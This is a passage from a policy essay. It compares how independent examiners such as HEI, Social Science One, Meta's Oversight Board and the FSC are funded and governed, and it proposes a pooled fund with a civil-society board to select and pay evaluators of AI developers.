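HEI's funding has become less evenly split since then. The EPA gave it $25 million for 2015–2020, about $5 million a year, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). The agency's latest five-year grant, which began in September 2025, is worth $15 million, or $3 million a year. Industry contributions have held steady at about $5.3 million a year, according to the *HEI Annual Report 2025* (2025). If both continue at these rates, industry will supply nearly two-thirds of their combined contribution.

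The EPA also paid HEI $5.1 million for energy research in the year to June 2025, so it still provided more than half of HEI's total income, but that money supports a separate programme. HEI's net assets fell from $10.6 million to $5.9 million in two years. The EPA keeps its say over the board however much it pays, but an institute with shrinking reserves may find it harder to disappoint the sponsor that gives more.

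### Social Science One

Social Science One had independent funding but no control over the data. Academics at Harvard and Stanford set it up in 2018 so that outside researchers could study Facebook's effect on elections and democracy. Eight philanthropic organisations paid for the research, including the Hewlett Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation, whose politics are quite different. The Social Science Research Council (2019), a US nonprofit, recruited academics to review the proposals for quality and ethics. Facebook was to supply the data and had promised not to review the findings before publication.

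Social Science One announced the first successful proposals in April 2019. BuzzFeed News reported that many teams were still waiting for key data that August, and that Facebook, citing privacy, had withheld some of what it originally offered. The funders then threatened to leave, complaining that the 83 selected scholars had received "only a portion of what they were told they could expect" (Reuters, *Researchers studying Facebook's impact on democracy threaten to quit*, 2019). They gave Facebook until 30 September to provide the rest.

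Facebook didn't deliver the data it had promised. In December, the project's own leaders wrote in Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) that academics still had nothing close to adequate access. Facebook had provided a tool for examining posts on public pages and a reduced set of data on shared web links, which the committee considered "extremely limited in scientific value". John Arnold, one of the funders, concluded that "little could be learned" from the data, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Facebook Gives Researchers Too Little Data to Complete Project, Donor Says* (2019).

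Facebook and Social Science One gave a gentler account in a joint statement, thanking the funders for their work over a "planned one year term" and promising that researchers would continue to get data. The Hewlett Foundation also said the project was winding down as planned, but it blamed "technical and legal complexities" for the missing data. The funders had publicly set a deadline, so it is hard to believe they would have left when they did if Facebook had kept its promise.

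Privacy was a real obstacle, because the links people share can reveal their politics. HEI had faced a similar problem with medical records and solved it by letting one vetted team use them at a secure site. Facebook's data covered far more people and was meant for many more research teams, so the same solution might not have worked. But Facebook decided how much protection privacy required, and neither the funders nor the academics could overrule it.

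Facebook released a much larger set of link data in early 2020. An Italian researcher later noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published, and in September 2021 Facebook admitted that the data left out about half of its US users, those whose political leanings it couldn't infer. The omission may have been an honest mistake, but it lasted more than a year and undermined work researchers had already done. Social Science One's researchers could only analyse what Facebook gave them, whereas HEI had sent auditors to check a sample of the original Six Cities records.

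The funders also had very little leverage. Their main threat was to stop paying for the research, which would hurt the academics much more than Facebook. In *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson*, Nelson (2019) promised to pay current researchers their full grants even if the data never arrived. This was fair to the researchers, who had done nothing wrong, but it couldn't get them the data.

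### Meta's Oversight Board

Facebook, now called Meta, created the Oversight Board to review its hardest decisions about what people may post. The board examines Meta directly and doesn't fund other examiners, but it is a useful precedent because Meta funds it through a trust. Meta gave the trust an initial $130 million in 2019. Axios' *Facebook spends $130 million to fund content oversight board* (2019) explains that the trust has at least three individual trustees and a corporate one, who approve the board's yearly budget.

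Facebook (now Meta) ran the search for the first individual trustees of the Oversight Board's trust. It also chose the board's first co-chairs, who then helped it pick the other early members. The board selects cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals, and publishes its decisions.

The Oversight Board's trust is irrevocable, so Meta can't take its money back. According to the board, the trust can spend Meta's contributions only on funding, managing and overseeing the board. Meta can't stop next month's salaries over a ruling it dislikes, and a new chief executive couldn't move the money to another project.

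This protects only the money Meta has already paid. Meta has had to add more several times:

- In July 2022 it committed $150 million over three years, an average of $50 million a year.
- In 2024 it promised at least $30 million a year for three years.
- In May 2026 it promised enough to keep the board running through 2028. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*, reports that the amount was not disclosed.

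The minimum Meta promised in 2024 was 40% below the earlier average, though Meta may have paid more. Because nobody has published the 2026 figure, outsiders can't tell whether the board's budget is growing or shrinking. The board's members will know, and as 2028 approaches they will also know that Meta is deciding whether to keep funding the board.

There is some evidence that the Oversight Board criticises Meta anyway. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* reports that the board rebuked the company in 2025 over changes to its fact-checking, and that Meta renewed the funding the next year. As with METR's criticism of Anthropic, one case doesn't show that criticism is always safe. Because the amount is secret, we also can't rule out that Meta reduced the funding in response.

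Funding the Oversight Board through a trust doesn't oblige Meta to cooperate with it. Axios' *Meta provides another $150 million in funding for its Oversight Board* (2022) reports that in May 2022 Meta withdrew its request for the board's advice on moderating posts about Russia's war in Ukraine, which the board called "disappointing". In *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*, the board's co-chair, Paolo Carozza, wrote that Meta had renewed its commitment to refer difficult cases, consult the board on policy and respond publicly to its recommendations. So the board depends on Meta to renew its cooperation as well as its funding. If Meta stopped referring questions or answering recommendations, the trust could still fund the board, but the board would have much less to do.

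### The Foundation for a Smoke-Free World

In September 2017 Philip Morris International (PMI), which makes Marlboro cigarettes, promised about $80 million a year for 12 years to a new nonprofit, the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. That would have come to $960 million. Meyer (2017), in *Philip Morris Pledges Almost $1 Billion to Anti-Smoking Fight*, noted that PMI was the only contributor to the supposedly independent foundation.

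On paper, the foundation was independent of PMI. Its head, Derek Yach, a former World Health Organization (WHO) official, wrote that no board member could have ties to tobacco companies. Even the profile *Foundation for a Smoke-Free World* on Tobacco Tactics, a website that monitors the tobacco industry, reported no known direct links between the board and the industry. The World Economic Forum described the foundation as independent while naming PMI as the source of its money.

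The WHO nevertheless urged governments to stay away from the foundation. According to the limbic, the WHO argued that a company that truly wanted a smoke-free world would support tobacco taxes, graphic warnings and advertising bans, but PMI lobbied and went to court against such policies. Dozens of organisations, including leading schools of public health, also refused to work with the foundation, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Philip Morris Phony Foundation*.

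A rule about board members couldn't resolve this objection. PMI was trying to move smokers from cigarettes to its own "smoke-free" products, and the foundation's mission included research on less harmful alternatives to smoking. Even an honest board could therefore have helped PMI by pursuing that mission. Health bodies that took part would also have lent credibility to a company they were fighting elsewhere.

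The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids goes further and claims that the foundation coordinates closely with PMI. The group has a strong interest in the dispute, so this claim needs independent support, but the WHO's argument doesn't depend on it.

The refusal may have prevented some good research on helping people quit smoking, and tobacco funding doesn't make a well-run study false. But health bodies had little reason to take the risk when PMI could have shown its sincerity by dropping its opposition to tobacco taxes.

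PMI also reduced its long-term funding and then ended it. In 2022 it paid $17.5 million, less than a quarter of the original yearly sum, although the agreement by then allowed up to $35 million. Tobacco Tactics counts this as the fourth significant reduction in four years. In 2023 PMI ended the agreement with a final grant of $122.5 million, on top of that year's $17.5 million. The foundation changed its name to Global Action to End Smoking in May 2024.

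The final grant equals seven more years of funding at the 2022 rate. It probably made the foundation more independent, since PMI could no longer cut the next payment. The WHO's objection still applied, because the money came from PMI.

### Opposed payers, data and money in advance

| Body | Who paid | Rules for its leaders | Who chose the work | What the payer or examined company still controlled |
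|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health Effects Institute | EPA and vehicle makers | Both payers must agree to the board; no sponsors' employees | Scientific committee, within a plan that sponsors help to shape | The size of future grants |
| Social Science One | Eight philanthropic organisations | Academics founded and led it | Academic reviewers | Facebook controlled the data |
| Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust | Meta searched for the first trustees | The board, from appeals and referrals | Future top-ups and requests for policy advice |
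| Foundation for a Smoke-Free World | Philip Morris International | No board member with tobacco ties | The foundation, within a mission that suited PMI | Each year's payment, until 2023 |

Having several funders helps most when they want different findings. Twenty-eight vehicle makers could have funded HEI by themselves, but most of them would have welcomed the finding that exhaust does little harm. Because the EPA also paid, each side had a reason to resist a board biased towards the other. Insurers that pay for crash tests also have different interests from the carmakers they examine. PMI had no co-funder with opposing interests.

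But HEI's success may owe as much to the law as to its design. Vehicle makers already had to test their emissions, and the EPA could set limits that were very expensive to meet. A joint institute gave them some influence over research that would affect them anyway. Facebook was under no similar pressure to give academics its data. Four cases are too few to separate the effect of a good board from that of a powerful regulator.

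Control of data matters even when the funding is independent. Social Science One's funders had no stake in protecting Facebook, and academics chose the projects, yet the research stalled. HEI is an encouraging but imperfect contrast, because the disputed data in the Six Cities case belonged to university researchers, not to the companies paying HEI, and political pressure also pushed Harvard to hand it over. The case shows that an independent body can examine confidential records safely and publish what it finds, but not that a fund can get a company to open its own records.

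Committing money in advance makes an examiner's funding more secure but doesn't guarantee its credibility. Meta's trust protects the board from being suddenly defunded as punishment, while PMI could shrink its 12-year pledge almost as soon as it had made it. An examiner is therefore much better off with a payment into an irrevocable trust than with a larger pledge that the payer can revise. But HEI earned its reputation on grants that its sponsors had to keep renewing, and PMI's foundation had years of money in hand by the end of 2023 without having won over the health bodies that mattered most.

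## How would such a fund work for AI evaluators?

AI already has one intermediary fund, but it is small and pays for research, not examinations of particular companies. Two published proposals would have a neutral body choose and pay the people who examine each developer. That body would have to find enough qualified evaluators, persuade developers to give them access, and raise money from those same developers, which could withdraw.

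### The AI Safety Fund

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the Packard Foundation, Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn also contributed, bringing the total committed to more than $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* presents the fund partly as a way to keep the companies' promise, made at the White House that year, to help outsiders find and report weaknesses in their systems. Unlike the Health Effects Institute, the fund received no money from a regulator. Tallinn had also invested in Anthropic.

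The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit separate from the developers, managed the fund's grants with advice from independent experts, grantmakers and experts from AI companies.

In April 2024 the fund announced its first grants, for researchers it had invited. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the fund would pay only for research on models that companies had already deployed. This avoided disputes over access to unreleased models, but it also meant that nobody could use the money to study a model before its release, when a warning would be most useful.

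Later that year the fund invited open applications on biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI agents. The AI Safety Fund's request for proposals on cybersecurity (*RFP*, 2024) offered $350,000 to $600,000 per project, and the one on agents set a limit of $500,000. Every project had to finish within a year. The fund judged applications on criteria such as likely impact, feasibility, the team's qualifications and plans for peer review. Applicants had to comply with a conflict-of-interest policy, and the fund promised not to disqualify anyone for criticizing the companies behind it.

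More than 100 proposals came in. On 11 December 2025 the Forum named 11 recipients, who shared more than $5 million, an average of at least $450,000 each. They included Apollo Research, SecureBio, FAR.AI, Faculty and several universities. The public announcement came more than ten months after the January application deadlines.

By then the Frontier Model Forum had taken over management of the fund from Meridian, which announced in June 2025 that it was closing, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The developers' own trade association now manages money meant for independent research on their models. The grants don't suggest that the Forum favoured topics comfortable for developers, since SecureBio's project tests whether AI agents can carry out tasks that enable large-scale harm. But if the fund turns down a proposal critical of developers in future, the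 applicant will have more reason to suspect their influence.

The fund may be nearing its end. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page lists two rounds of grants and says the remaining money will go to narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems. The second round used about half the original sum. The companies could refill the fund, but even at full size it was about a seventh of METR's recent funding commitments.

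It also left direct ties between developers and evaluators in place. At least three of the 11 recipients (Apollo, SecureBio and Faculty) work directly with OpenAI or Anthropic.

### A pooled fund that picks the assessors

Koivula and Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. The Frontier Model Forum would bring its founding members together and supply the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. The largest developers would then each contribute in proportion to their investment in general-purpose AI. As an example, Koivula and Tlaie suggest 0.05% of a company's capital expenditure on it, meaning spending on long-lived assets such as data centres. A company spending $19 billion to $100 billion would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to what large listed American companies pay for financial audits. Philanthropists could add more.

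The central rule is that the fund selects and pays the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with input from industry and civil society, and would accept only assessors with good security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). Assessors would use approved methods, which the fund would update as the technology changed. A second person would check important decisions. After a set period, the fund would move each assessor to a different company, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies.

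Koivula and Tlaie would let assessors examine models in secure test environments or with encrypted analysis, so that they could work without taking a developer's secrets away. Assessors would have a protected channel for reporting interference, and a company that retaliated would face sanctions. In the long run, Koivula and Tlaie want formal accreditation, liability laws and lower insurance premiums for companies that undergo credible assessments.

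The plan rightly separates payer from examiner, but it is vague about who would impose the sanctions. It also cites Meridian's management of the AI Safety Fund as a precedent for independent administration, although Meridian had announced its closure the month before. Any new fund should decide at the start who takes over if its manager closes, and exclude the payers' trade association.

### A federal clearinghouse

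The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body, not a charity or an industry association. Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, want this clearinghouse to do four things:

- oversee AI auditing firms directly
- accredit auditors against minimum standards
- collect fees from developers that opt in, and use them to support an industry of auditors that new firms can enter
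- assign auditors to audits, so that developers don't choose their own

They argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies, and they propose that private auditors do the technical work under government oversight. But if agencies have become more partisan, a federal clearinghouse could be partisan too, and an administration on good terms with one developer might influence which auditor that developer gets. This is a good reason to have someone outside government assign the auditors.

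A nongovernmental fund could do much of what the clearinghouse would do. It could collect fees under contract, keep its own list of approved evaluators, give grants to new ones and assign the work. But it couldn't give its approval legal force, supervise auditing firms that didn't want its money, or compel a developer to accept an audit. A sensible division would have the government license evaluators and a civil-society fund choose among those with licences.

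### Collecting the money

A levy needs a base that developers can't easily shrink. A levy on capital expenditure would collect money while a company is building its models, before it has earned much from them. However, a developer that rents computing from a cloud company may spend little on its own data centres, and so would pay too little. A levy on revenue would avoid this problem but miss developers that haven't sold anything yet. For a company like Google, it would also require separating AI income from advertising income.

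Suppose the fund uses revenue, and three developers each pay 0.05% of it.

| Developer | Yearly revenue | Yearly payment | Share of the fund | Fund's income if it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $70 billion | $35 million | 45% | $42.5 million |
| B | $65 billion | $32.5 million | 42% | $45 million |
| C | $20 billion | $10 million | 13% | $67.5 million |
| Total | $155 billion | $77.5 million | 100% | |

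The levy would raise a large budget for this field. The Decoder reports that AVERI wanted $13 million to cover 14 staff. If that is one year's budget, each person costs about $930,000 a year, and the levy could support around 83 people. Keeping a ten-person team at each of the three developers for a full year would cost about $28 million. The rest could pay for repeat tests, work on companies outside the fund, and savings.

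Competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves, so a shared fund could create legal risk. Koivula and Tlaie think independent management would help, but they give no legal analysis. Contributing to the fund is probably less risky than other dealings it could lead to between developers, who might use its meetings to discuss when to release their models or agree to exclude an evaluator they all disliked. To reduce the risk, each developer could deal with the fund separately and have no say in what evaluators earn or who gets the work.

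Some developers will also stay out of the fund. They could still use the testing methods that the others paid for, and they would benefit if outside scrutiny made customers trust AI products in general. Staying out would save them only 0.05% of revenue, so the developers most likely to do so are those that want to avoid scrutiny.

Without a law requiring developers to contribute, a fund can only make staying out less attractive. It could let only contributors advertise that an independent evaluator had examined their models, and publish a list of large developers that don't contribute. It could also pay evaluators to test the released models of companies outside the fund, as METR tested DeepSeek's. Developers that didn't contribute would then still get some scrutiny, although evaluators would see much less of their work than of contributors'.

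### When the largest payer threatens to leave

If developer A left, it would save one two-thousandth of its revenue and the fund would lose 45% of its income. Even if A never threatened to leave, the fund's managers could see that one harsh report might cost them nearly half their budget, and they might give A's next assessment to a gentler evaluator.

If A left, a reserve would let the fund keep all its evaluators at work while it looked for new money or waited for A to change its mind. A full year's income, $77.5 million, would replace A's $35 million a year for a little over two years. If A and B left together, it would last about 14 months. Building this reserve by saving a fifth of the levy each year would take five years, and the fund would be easiest to threaten during that time. Developers could avoid this delay by paying two years' contributions at the start.

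Binding pledges make leaving slower and more expensive. If every developer had to give three years' notice, A would still owe about $105 million when it announced its departure. By the time A's payments stopped, the report that had angered it would be at least three years old. The notice should run from the day a developer decides to leave, because if all the pledges expired in the same year, the fund would face the pressure that Meta's Oversight Board will face as 2028 approaches. The fund would also need a contract it could enforce in court, so that no developer could reduce its pledge as Philip Morris International did.

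More payers would also help. To bring A's share down to a quarter, the fund would need another $62.5 million a year from sources other than the three developers. METR's recent fundraising suggests this may be possible, but many of the same donors already support evaluators directly and may not want to pay twice.

An endowment would be the safest source of money and also the most expensive. If it paid out 4% a year, it would need to hold $500 million to provide $20 million a year, $875 million to make up for the loss of A, and about $1.9 billion to replace the whole levy. A smaller endowment could still pay for the fund's own staff and a few evaluators, so the fund would survive even if every developer left.

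A $500 million endowment would equal less than 1% of the estimated value of the shares that Anthropic plans to put into its own charitable fund, so it is more realistic than it sounds. If Anthropic gave that much in shares to an irrevocable trust and the trustees promptly sold them, the endowment wouldn't depend on the company's goodwill or share price. Some critics would still object to where the money came from.

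### Choosing the evaluators

A fund would first have to decide which evaluators are qualified. It could start from California's public registry of evaluators. State laws enacted in September 2026 create the registry and set standards for verification organisations, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). The fund would then check each evaluator's security, expertise and conflicts of interest itself.

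The Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes the FRONTIER Act, a US House bill that would require the largest developers to retain licensed verifiers. Licensing doesn't stop a developer from picking the most lenient licensed evaluator. Under a fund, developers would lose that choice, as the plants did in the Gujarat experiment.

Evaluators differ too much in skill for a pure lottery to make much sense, but a fund could shortlist the groups able to do a particular job and draw one of them by lot. The shortlist will often be very short. Suppose six groups can test a model's hacking skills. Two have conflicts of interest with the developer and another has no free staff, so three remain. If the developer can reject one for security reasons, the draw will be between two groups it probably knows well. For biological risks there might be only one candidate.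 A developer should therefore have to give specific reasons for an objection, and the fund should decide whether they are good enough.

The shortage of evaluators is probably the strongest practical objection to a large fund. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out that no institution has evaluated the most capable models at scale. The three ten-person teams in the example would cost just over a third of the levy, but they would need 30 specialists, more than half the number of people METR employs. If the fund spent its whole budget at once, it might mainly raise the salaries of people who already do this work.

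The AI Safety Fund's experience is mildly encouraging, because it had to turn down roughly nine out of ten proposals, and some of those applicants could presumably become evaluators with steady funding. However, they had applied for research projects of a year or less, and a team that can build a good test may not have the security or experience to work inside a developer. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), suggests some ways to increase the supply of evaluators, including money for education, prizes, and help with data and computing. A fund could pay for all of these in its first years and expand its assessments as more people became qualified.

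The shortage also makes rotation harder, because there may be no other team to take over. The fund could instead move a third of a team each year, so that the remaining members still know the developer's systems.

### Getting access

A fund can pay for an evaluator's time, but it can't make a developer grant access. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* notes that developers often deny full access to organisations they have no relationship with. An AI fund would have the same weakness as Social Science One unless developers had to grant access as a condition of joining.

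The fund could write standard terms and have each developer sign them before learning which evaluator it would get. The terms would cover access to models and documents, interviews with staff, redactions and the time available. This would stop a developer from offering a new evaluator worse terms than it gives METR, and the fund would back a small evaluator in a dispute.

Some developers may refuse to sign, or sign and then find reasons to withhold material. The contract could send disputes to an arbitrator with the security clearance to see the material. The fund could also publish each refusal and withhold its approval. Its harshest penalty would be to expel the developer, but expelling developer A would cost the fund $35 million a year. The contract should therefore require an expelled developer to keep paying through its full notice period.

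Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* calls on governments and industry to give independent evaluators funding and sufficient access to the most capable models. Anthropic and others who hold this view could show that they mean it by being the first to sign common terms. A developer that objected to the terms could still refuse to sign unless a law required it.

### Paying, re-checking and publishing

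The fund should set the fee before the work begins and pay it whatever the evaluator finds. The fee has to cover the cost of a thorough evaluation, including computing, so that evaluators aren't tempted to skip work or ask the developer for favours. The fund could hold back the last instalment until the evaluator delivers a complete report, but payment should never depend on whether the developer or the fund likes the report.

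Evaluators would still have to worry about who pays them, because a fund that assigned most of the field's work could ruin an evaluator by leaving it off the next shortlist. The fund could limit this power by publishing its reasons for each assignment and letting excluded evaluators appeal. Evaluators could also protect themselves by keeping some donors of their own, so it would be a mistake for philanthropists to give everything through a single fund, even a good one.

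Re-checks would give the fund some idea of whether its evaluators were careful. The second team shouldn't know the first team's answer. Re-checks work best for well-defined tests, because broader assessments are harder to repeat. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as evaluators move from testing a single model to testing a whole system or several interacting agents. Two honest teams could therefore reach different answers. For judgments about a company's safeguards, the second team could instead read the evidence and say whether it supports the conclusion.

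Even an accurate test result may not apply to the situations people care about. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure test results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. A fund can pay for tests in more settings, but nobody has yet invented a reliable way to tell how far the results apply, so the fund shouldn't reduce its assessments to a pass or fail.

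The evaluator should be free to publish its finished work without approval from the developer or the fund. The AI Safety Fund asked its researchers to publish openly unless doing so would cause harm or compromise privacy, and an assessment fund could follow the same rule. If an evaluator and a developer disagreed about a redaction, someone at the fund with access to the full report could decide within a fixed time.

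Alongside each report, the fund could publish the fee, how it chose the evaluator, and any access the developer refused. If the report listed few problems, readers could then tell whether the developer had restricted the evaluator's access.

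## What can a board drawn from civil society secure?

A fund that picks and pays evaluators needs to be run by people whom neither the developers nor the evaluators control. The obvious candidates come from consumer groups, unions, scientific bodies and rights organisations. A board of such people can protect the fund's budget and its choice of evaluators, but it can't make a developer give evaluators access to its systems, and its members have interests of their own.

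### What the board controls

A nonprofit's board usually approves the budget, appoints the chief executive, writes the conflict-of-interest rules, and approves grants or decides who does. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC), an international nonprofit that sets standards for responsible forestry and licenses a label for wood and paper, is a useful model because it shares these powers among groups that often disagree. Under FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the board appoints the director general, reviews their work at least once a year and approves the annual budget. The director general attends board meetings without a vote, and staff may not take instructions from anyone outside the organisation. FSC can accept money from companies and governments, but not on conditions that could compromise its independence.

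With powers like these, the board of an AI fund could keep paying an evaluator whose report had angered a developer, or dismiss a chief executive who left such evaluators off the shortlist. FSC also has some leverage over companies because many of them want its label. A new AI fund would start without that leverage or any legal power, so its evaluators would still depend on developers for access to unreleased models.

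*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined who designed 12 African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025 and who controlled their computing, data, funding and access to models. Teams that designed their own tests but relied on resources others could withdraw had at most partial independence. The only two projects with high independence designed their own tests and controlled their resources. As the researchers acknowledge, this result follows partly from their definition of independence, which includes the ability to run and repeat tests. It still describes a civil-society fund fairly well, because the board can let evaluators design their own tests but a developer can take away the means to run them.

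Adan and colleagues treat a philanthropic grant as a resource that the evaluator controls while the grant lasts. One of the two projects they consider highly independent, by Sunbird AI in Uganda, depended on a grant from the Hewlett Foundation, so the project's independence may end when the grant does. A board can address this risk because it decides how long the fund's own grants last.

The board should probably not see an evaluator's findings before the public does. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* proposes that a fund pay evaluators for reaching agreed milestones, without learning what they found. Whoever settles disputes over redactions must still read the full report, so that person should have no say over the evaluator's next grant.

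### Three ways to fill the seats

The simplest method is for board members to choose their own successors. They can look for skills the board lacks, and there is no election for anyone to pack. But people tend to pick successors they know and agree with, so whoever appoints the first members may influence the board for decades. Meta's role in finding the first trustees of the Oversight Board's trust carries this risk. A chief executive can also gain influence over the board that is supposed to supervise them by suggesting candidates to its busy members.

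Alternatively, outside organisations can nominate members. A consumer federation, a union federation and a science academy might appoint two each. A developer would then have to win over several organisations. It could try to do so with donations, since $1 million is a small sum for a developer but a large one for most consumer groups. Whoever chooses the nominating organisations also has a lot of power, because they decide which parts of civil society are represented. The fund could ask each organisation for three names and draw one by lot, to make it harder to place a particular person on the board.

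FSC members join an environmental, social or economic chamber, and each chamber elects four of the 12 board members. Elections let members replace a board they no longer trust, but they also let anyone gain influence by enrolling enough friendly members or getting them into the wrong chamber. In an AI fund, a consultant who earned most of her income from developers might apply as an academic.

FSC asks applicants for letters of support from two existing members and allows other members to challenge an application. However, its board screens the applicants and assigns them to chambers. Under FSC's *Rules of Procedure for the General Assembly 2025* (2025), the board also appoints the committee that verifies votes, although the committee must be balanced among the chambers. Sitting board members therefore have some influence over who elects them. An outside body could handle the applications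 and appoint the committee instead.

A new AI fund would have no members to hold an election, so it would probably be best to start by having several organisations nominate the board. The fund could add elections later if enough organisations joined to make them competitive.

### How the Forest Stewardship Council counts votes

FSC has more than 1,000 members, and its highest authority is a general assembly of them all. Each chamber has a third of the votes, however many members it has. Within each chamber, members from richer countries (the "North") and poorer ones (the "South") have half the votes each. In each half, individuals together can hold no more than 10% of the vote, and organisations hold the rest.

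Suppose 600 members belong to the economic chamber, 250 to the environmental and 150 to the social. If all members' votes counted equally, the economic chamber would have 60% of the vote and could decide everything. Under FSC's rules it has 33.3%. If another 600 companies joined the chamber, its share would stay the same, and each company's vote would count for about half as much.

To pass, a motion also needs a simple majority in every chamber and two-thirds of the vote overall, excluding abstentions, according to FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025*. The table shows three invented votes, assuming each chamber casts its full weight.

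| Environmental chamber in favour | Social chamber in favour | Economic chamber in favour | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 66.7% | Fails, because the economic chamber has no majority |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | Fails, because it falls short of two-thirds |
| 80% | 70% | 55% | 68.3% | Passes |

Requiring a majority in every chamber stops two united chambers, which can reach two-thirds by themselves, from overruling the third. The two-thirds rule stops narrow majorities in all three chambers from forcing a change on large minorities.

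These rules make it hard for any group to decide alone, but they let half of a single chamber, a sixth of the total vote, block a motion. *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting*, by the environmental campaign group Earthsight, gives examples from FSC's 2022 assembly. A motion to track the volume of certified wood through the supply chain, which would have made fraud harder, won 74% overall but only 46% in the economic chamber. Another, which would have required companies advertising a certain FSC certificate to handle some certified wood, won 69% overall but failed because 74% of the economic chamber opposed it. FSC's *Motions Outcome* also lists both motions as failed.

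A third motion, on the culture at FSC's headquarters, won only 52% overall, so it would have failed even without the economic chamber's opposition, which Earthsight blames for the defeat. The power to block motions also protected FSC's critics. Nearly three-quarters of the economic chamber supported a change to the rules on expelling members, which Earthsight saw as a way to remove organisations that had criticised FSC, but the environmental and social chambers rejected it.

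According to FSC's *Motions Outcomes*, the tracking proposal came back in 2025 as a "roadmap" for a digital information and volume control system, and FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* reports that members voted for it. The economic chamber's veto had therefore delayed the change by three years, and members approved a plan for the system that the earlier motion had requested, not the system itself. The 2025 agenda also included a proposal for a fourth chamber, for Indigenous peoples, but the rules as amended that October still provide for three.

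An AI fund with a board drawn entirely from civil society would have no economic chamber, but the groups on its board could still block each other. The fund should therefore require a majority in every group only for major decisions, such as changing its rules. An ordinary majority could approve grants, and existing grants could continue during a deadlock.

Attendance rules need similar care. FSC's 12-member board can't decide anything unless ten members attend, so three can block any decision by staying away. In an AI fund, three members could use such a rule to hold up an evaluator's renewal without voting against it. FSC avoids this problem in its general assembly, where a vote that fails for lack of attendance leads to a second ballot with no minimum turnout.

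### Terms, removal, recusal and published votes

FSC board members serve four-year terms, with no more than two in a row. Half the seats come up for election every two years, so an outsider who wanted to replace the whole board would have to succeed in two elections.

To remove a member for acting against FSC's interests, the chair first writes to them and gives them 30 days to show that they have changed their conduct. A majority of the board must then support removal, and so must the members, under the usual voting rules, which require a majority in every chamber. Two chambers therefore can't purge a troublesome member of the third, but a chamber can also protect a member who deserves to be removed. An AI fund could deal with the clearest cases by automatically ending the membership of anyone who hid a payment they had received from a developer.

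FSC's board members must sign a declaration of interests and, when they have a conflict, recuse themselves from both the discussion and the vote. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* recommends that no one evaluate a company in which they or an immediate family member directly own shares. A fund could apply the same test to its board.

Recusal can give a single member of a small board a veto. An FSC board decision needs at least seven votes, including two from each chamber. If two of a chamber's four members withdraw because of conflicts of interest, either of the other two can block the decision alone. A fund could avoid this by counting only the members who are still eligible to vote.

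FSC allows the industry it certifies on its board, where the economic chamber has a third of the seats, but it excludes trade associations, government-controlled bodies and the firms that certify forests. An AI fund should go further and exclude anyone who works for a developer, a major donor or an evaluator that might apply for money. Former employees could become eligible after a few years if they had sold their shares.

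Finally, a fund should publish its votes. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), which sets standards for another disputed commodity, reports turnout by sector. Its *Summary report and voting results of the 22nd General Assembly* (2025) lists 64 voters from palm growers, 26 from environmental and social organisations, and two from banks and investors, not counting proxies. If a fund gave every group equal weight, as FSC does, two voters could have as much power as 64. Publishing turnout would at least make this imbalance visible.

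A fund should probably publish how each board member voted, though the case for this is less clear. Publishing votes makes secret favours harder, but it also lets a developer or donor put pressure on a member's employer. A developer with friends on the board will probably find out how people voted anyway, whereas the public will know only if the fund publishes the votes.

### When companies share the board

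Several industries have bodies that companies and civil society govern together. The broadest study of them is *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by MSI Integrity, a nonprofit that had studied such bodies for about a decade. The study assessed 40 of them on who governed them, how demanding their standards were, how they monitored companies, and whether people harmed by a company could get redress. It concluded that they had not been effective at holding companies to account or protecting people from abuse, although they could be useful for dialogue and learning. Most gave no governing seats to the workers and communities they were supposed to protect.

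One reply is that the study can't show what would have happened without these initiatives. A weak standard may be better than none, especially where governments don't enforce the law. Some initiatives also set out mainly to write standards, so it may be unfair to judge them by whether they compensated victims. But a weak initiative can do harm if companies use membership to persuade the public or a regulator that no further action is needed.

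The same doubts arose about the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016 to discuss responsible AI. Companies provided much of its money and shared its board with people from nonprofits and universities. When the digital rights group Access Now resigned in October 2020, it said that civil society's role in the partnership was shrinking, and that it had not seen the partnership change member companies' attitudes or get them to consult civil society systematically. Access Now also wanted a ban on some uses of facial recognition, a position the partnership did not share.

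Access Now's departure reflects one organisation's judgment, and other nonprofits stayed. The partnership also never could compel its members to do anything, so a different board would probably have done little to address Access Now's main complaint.

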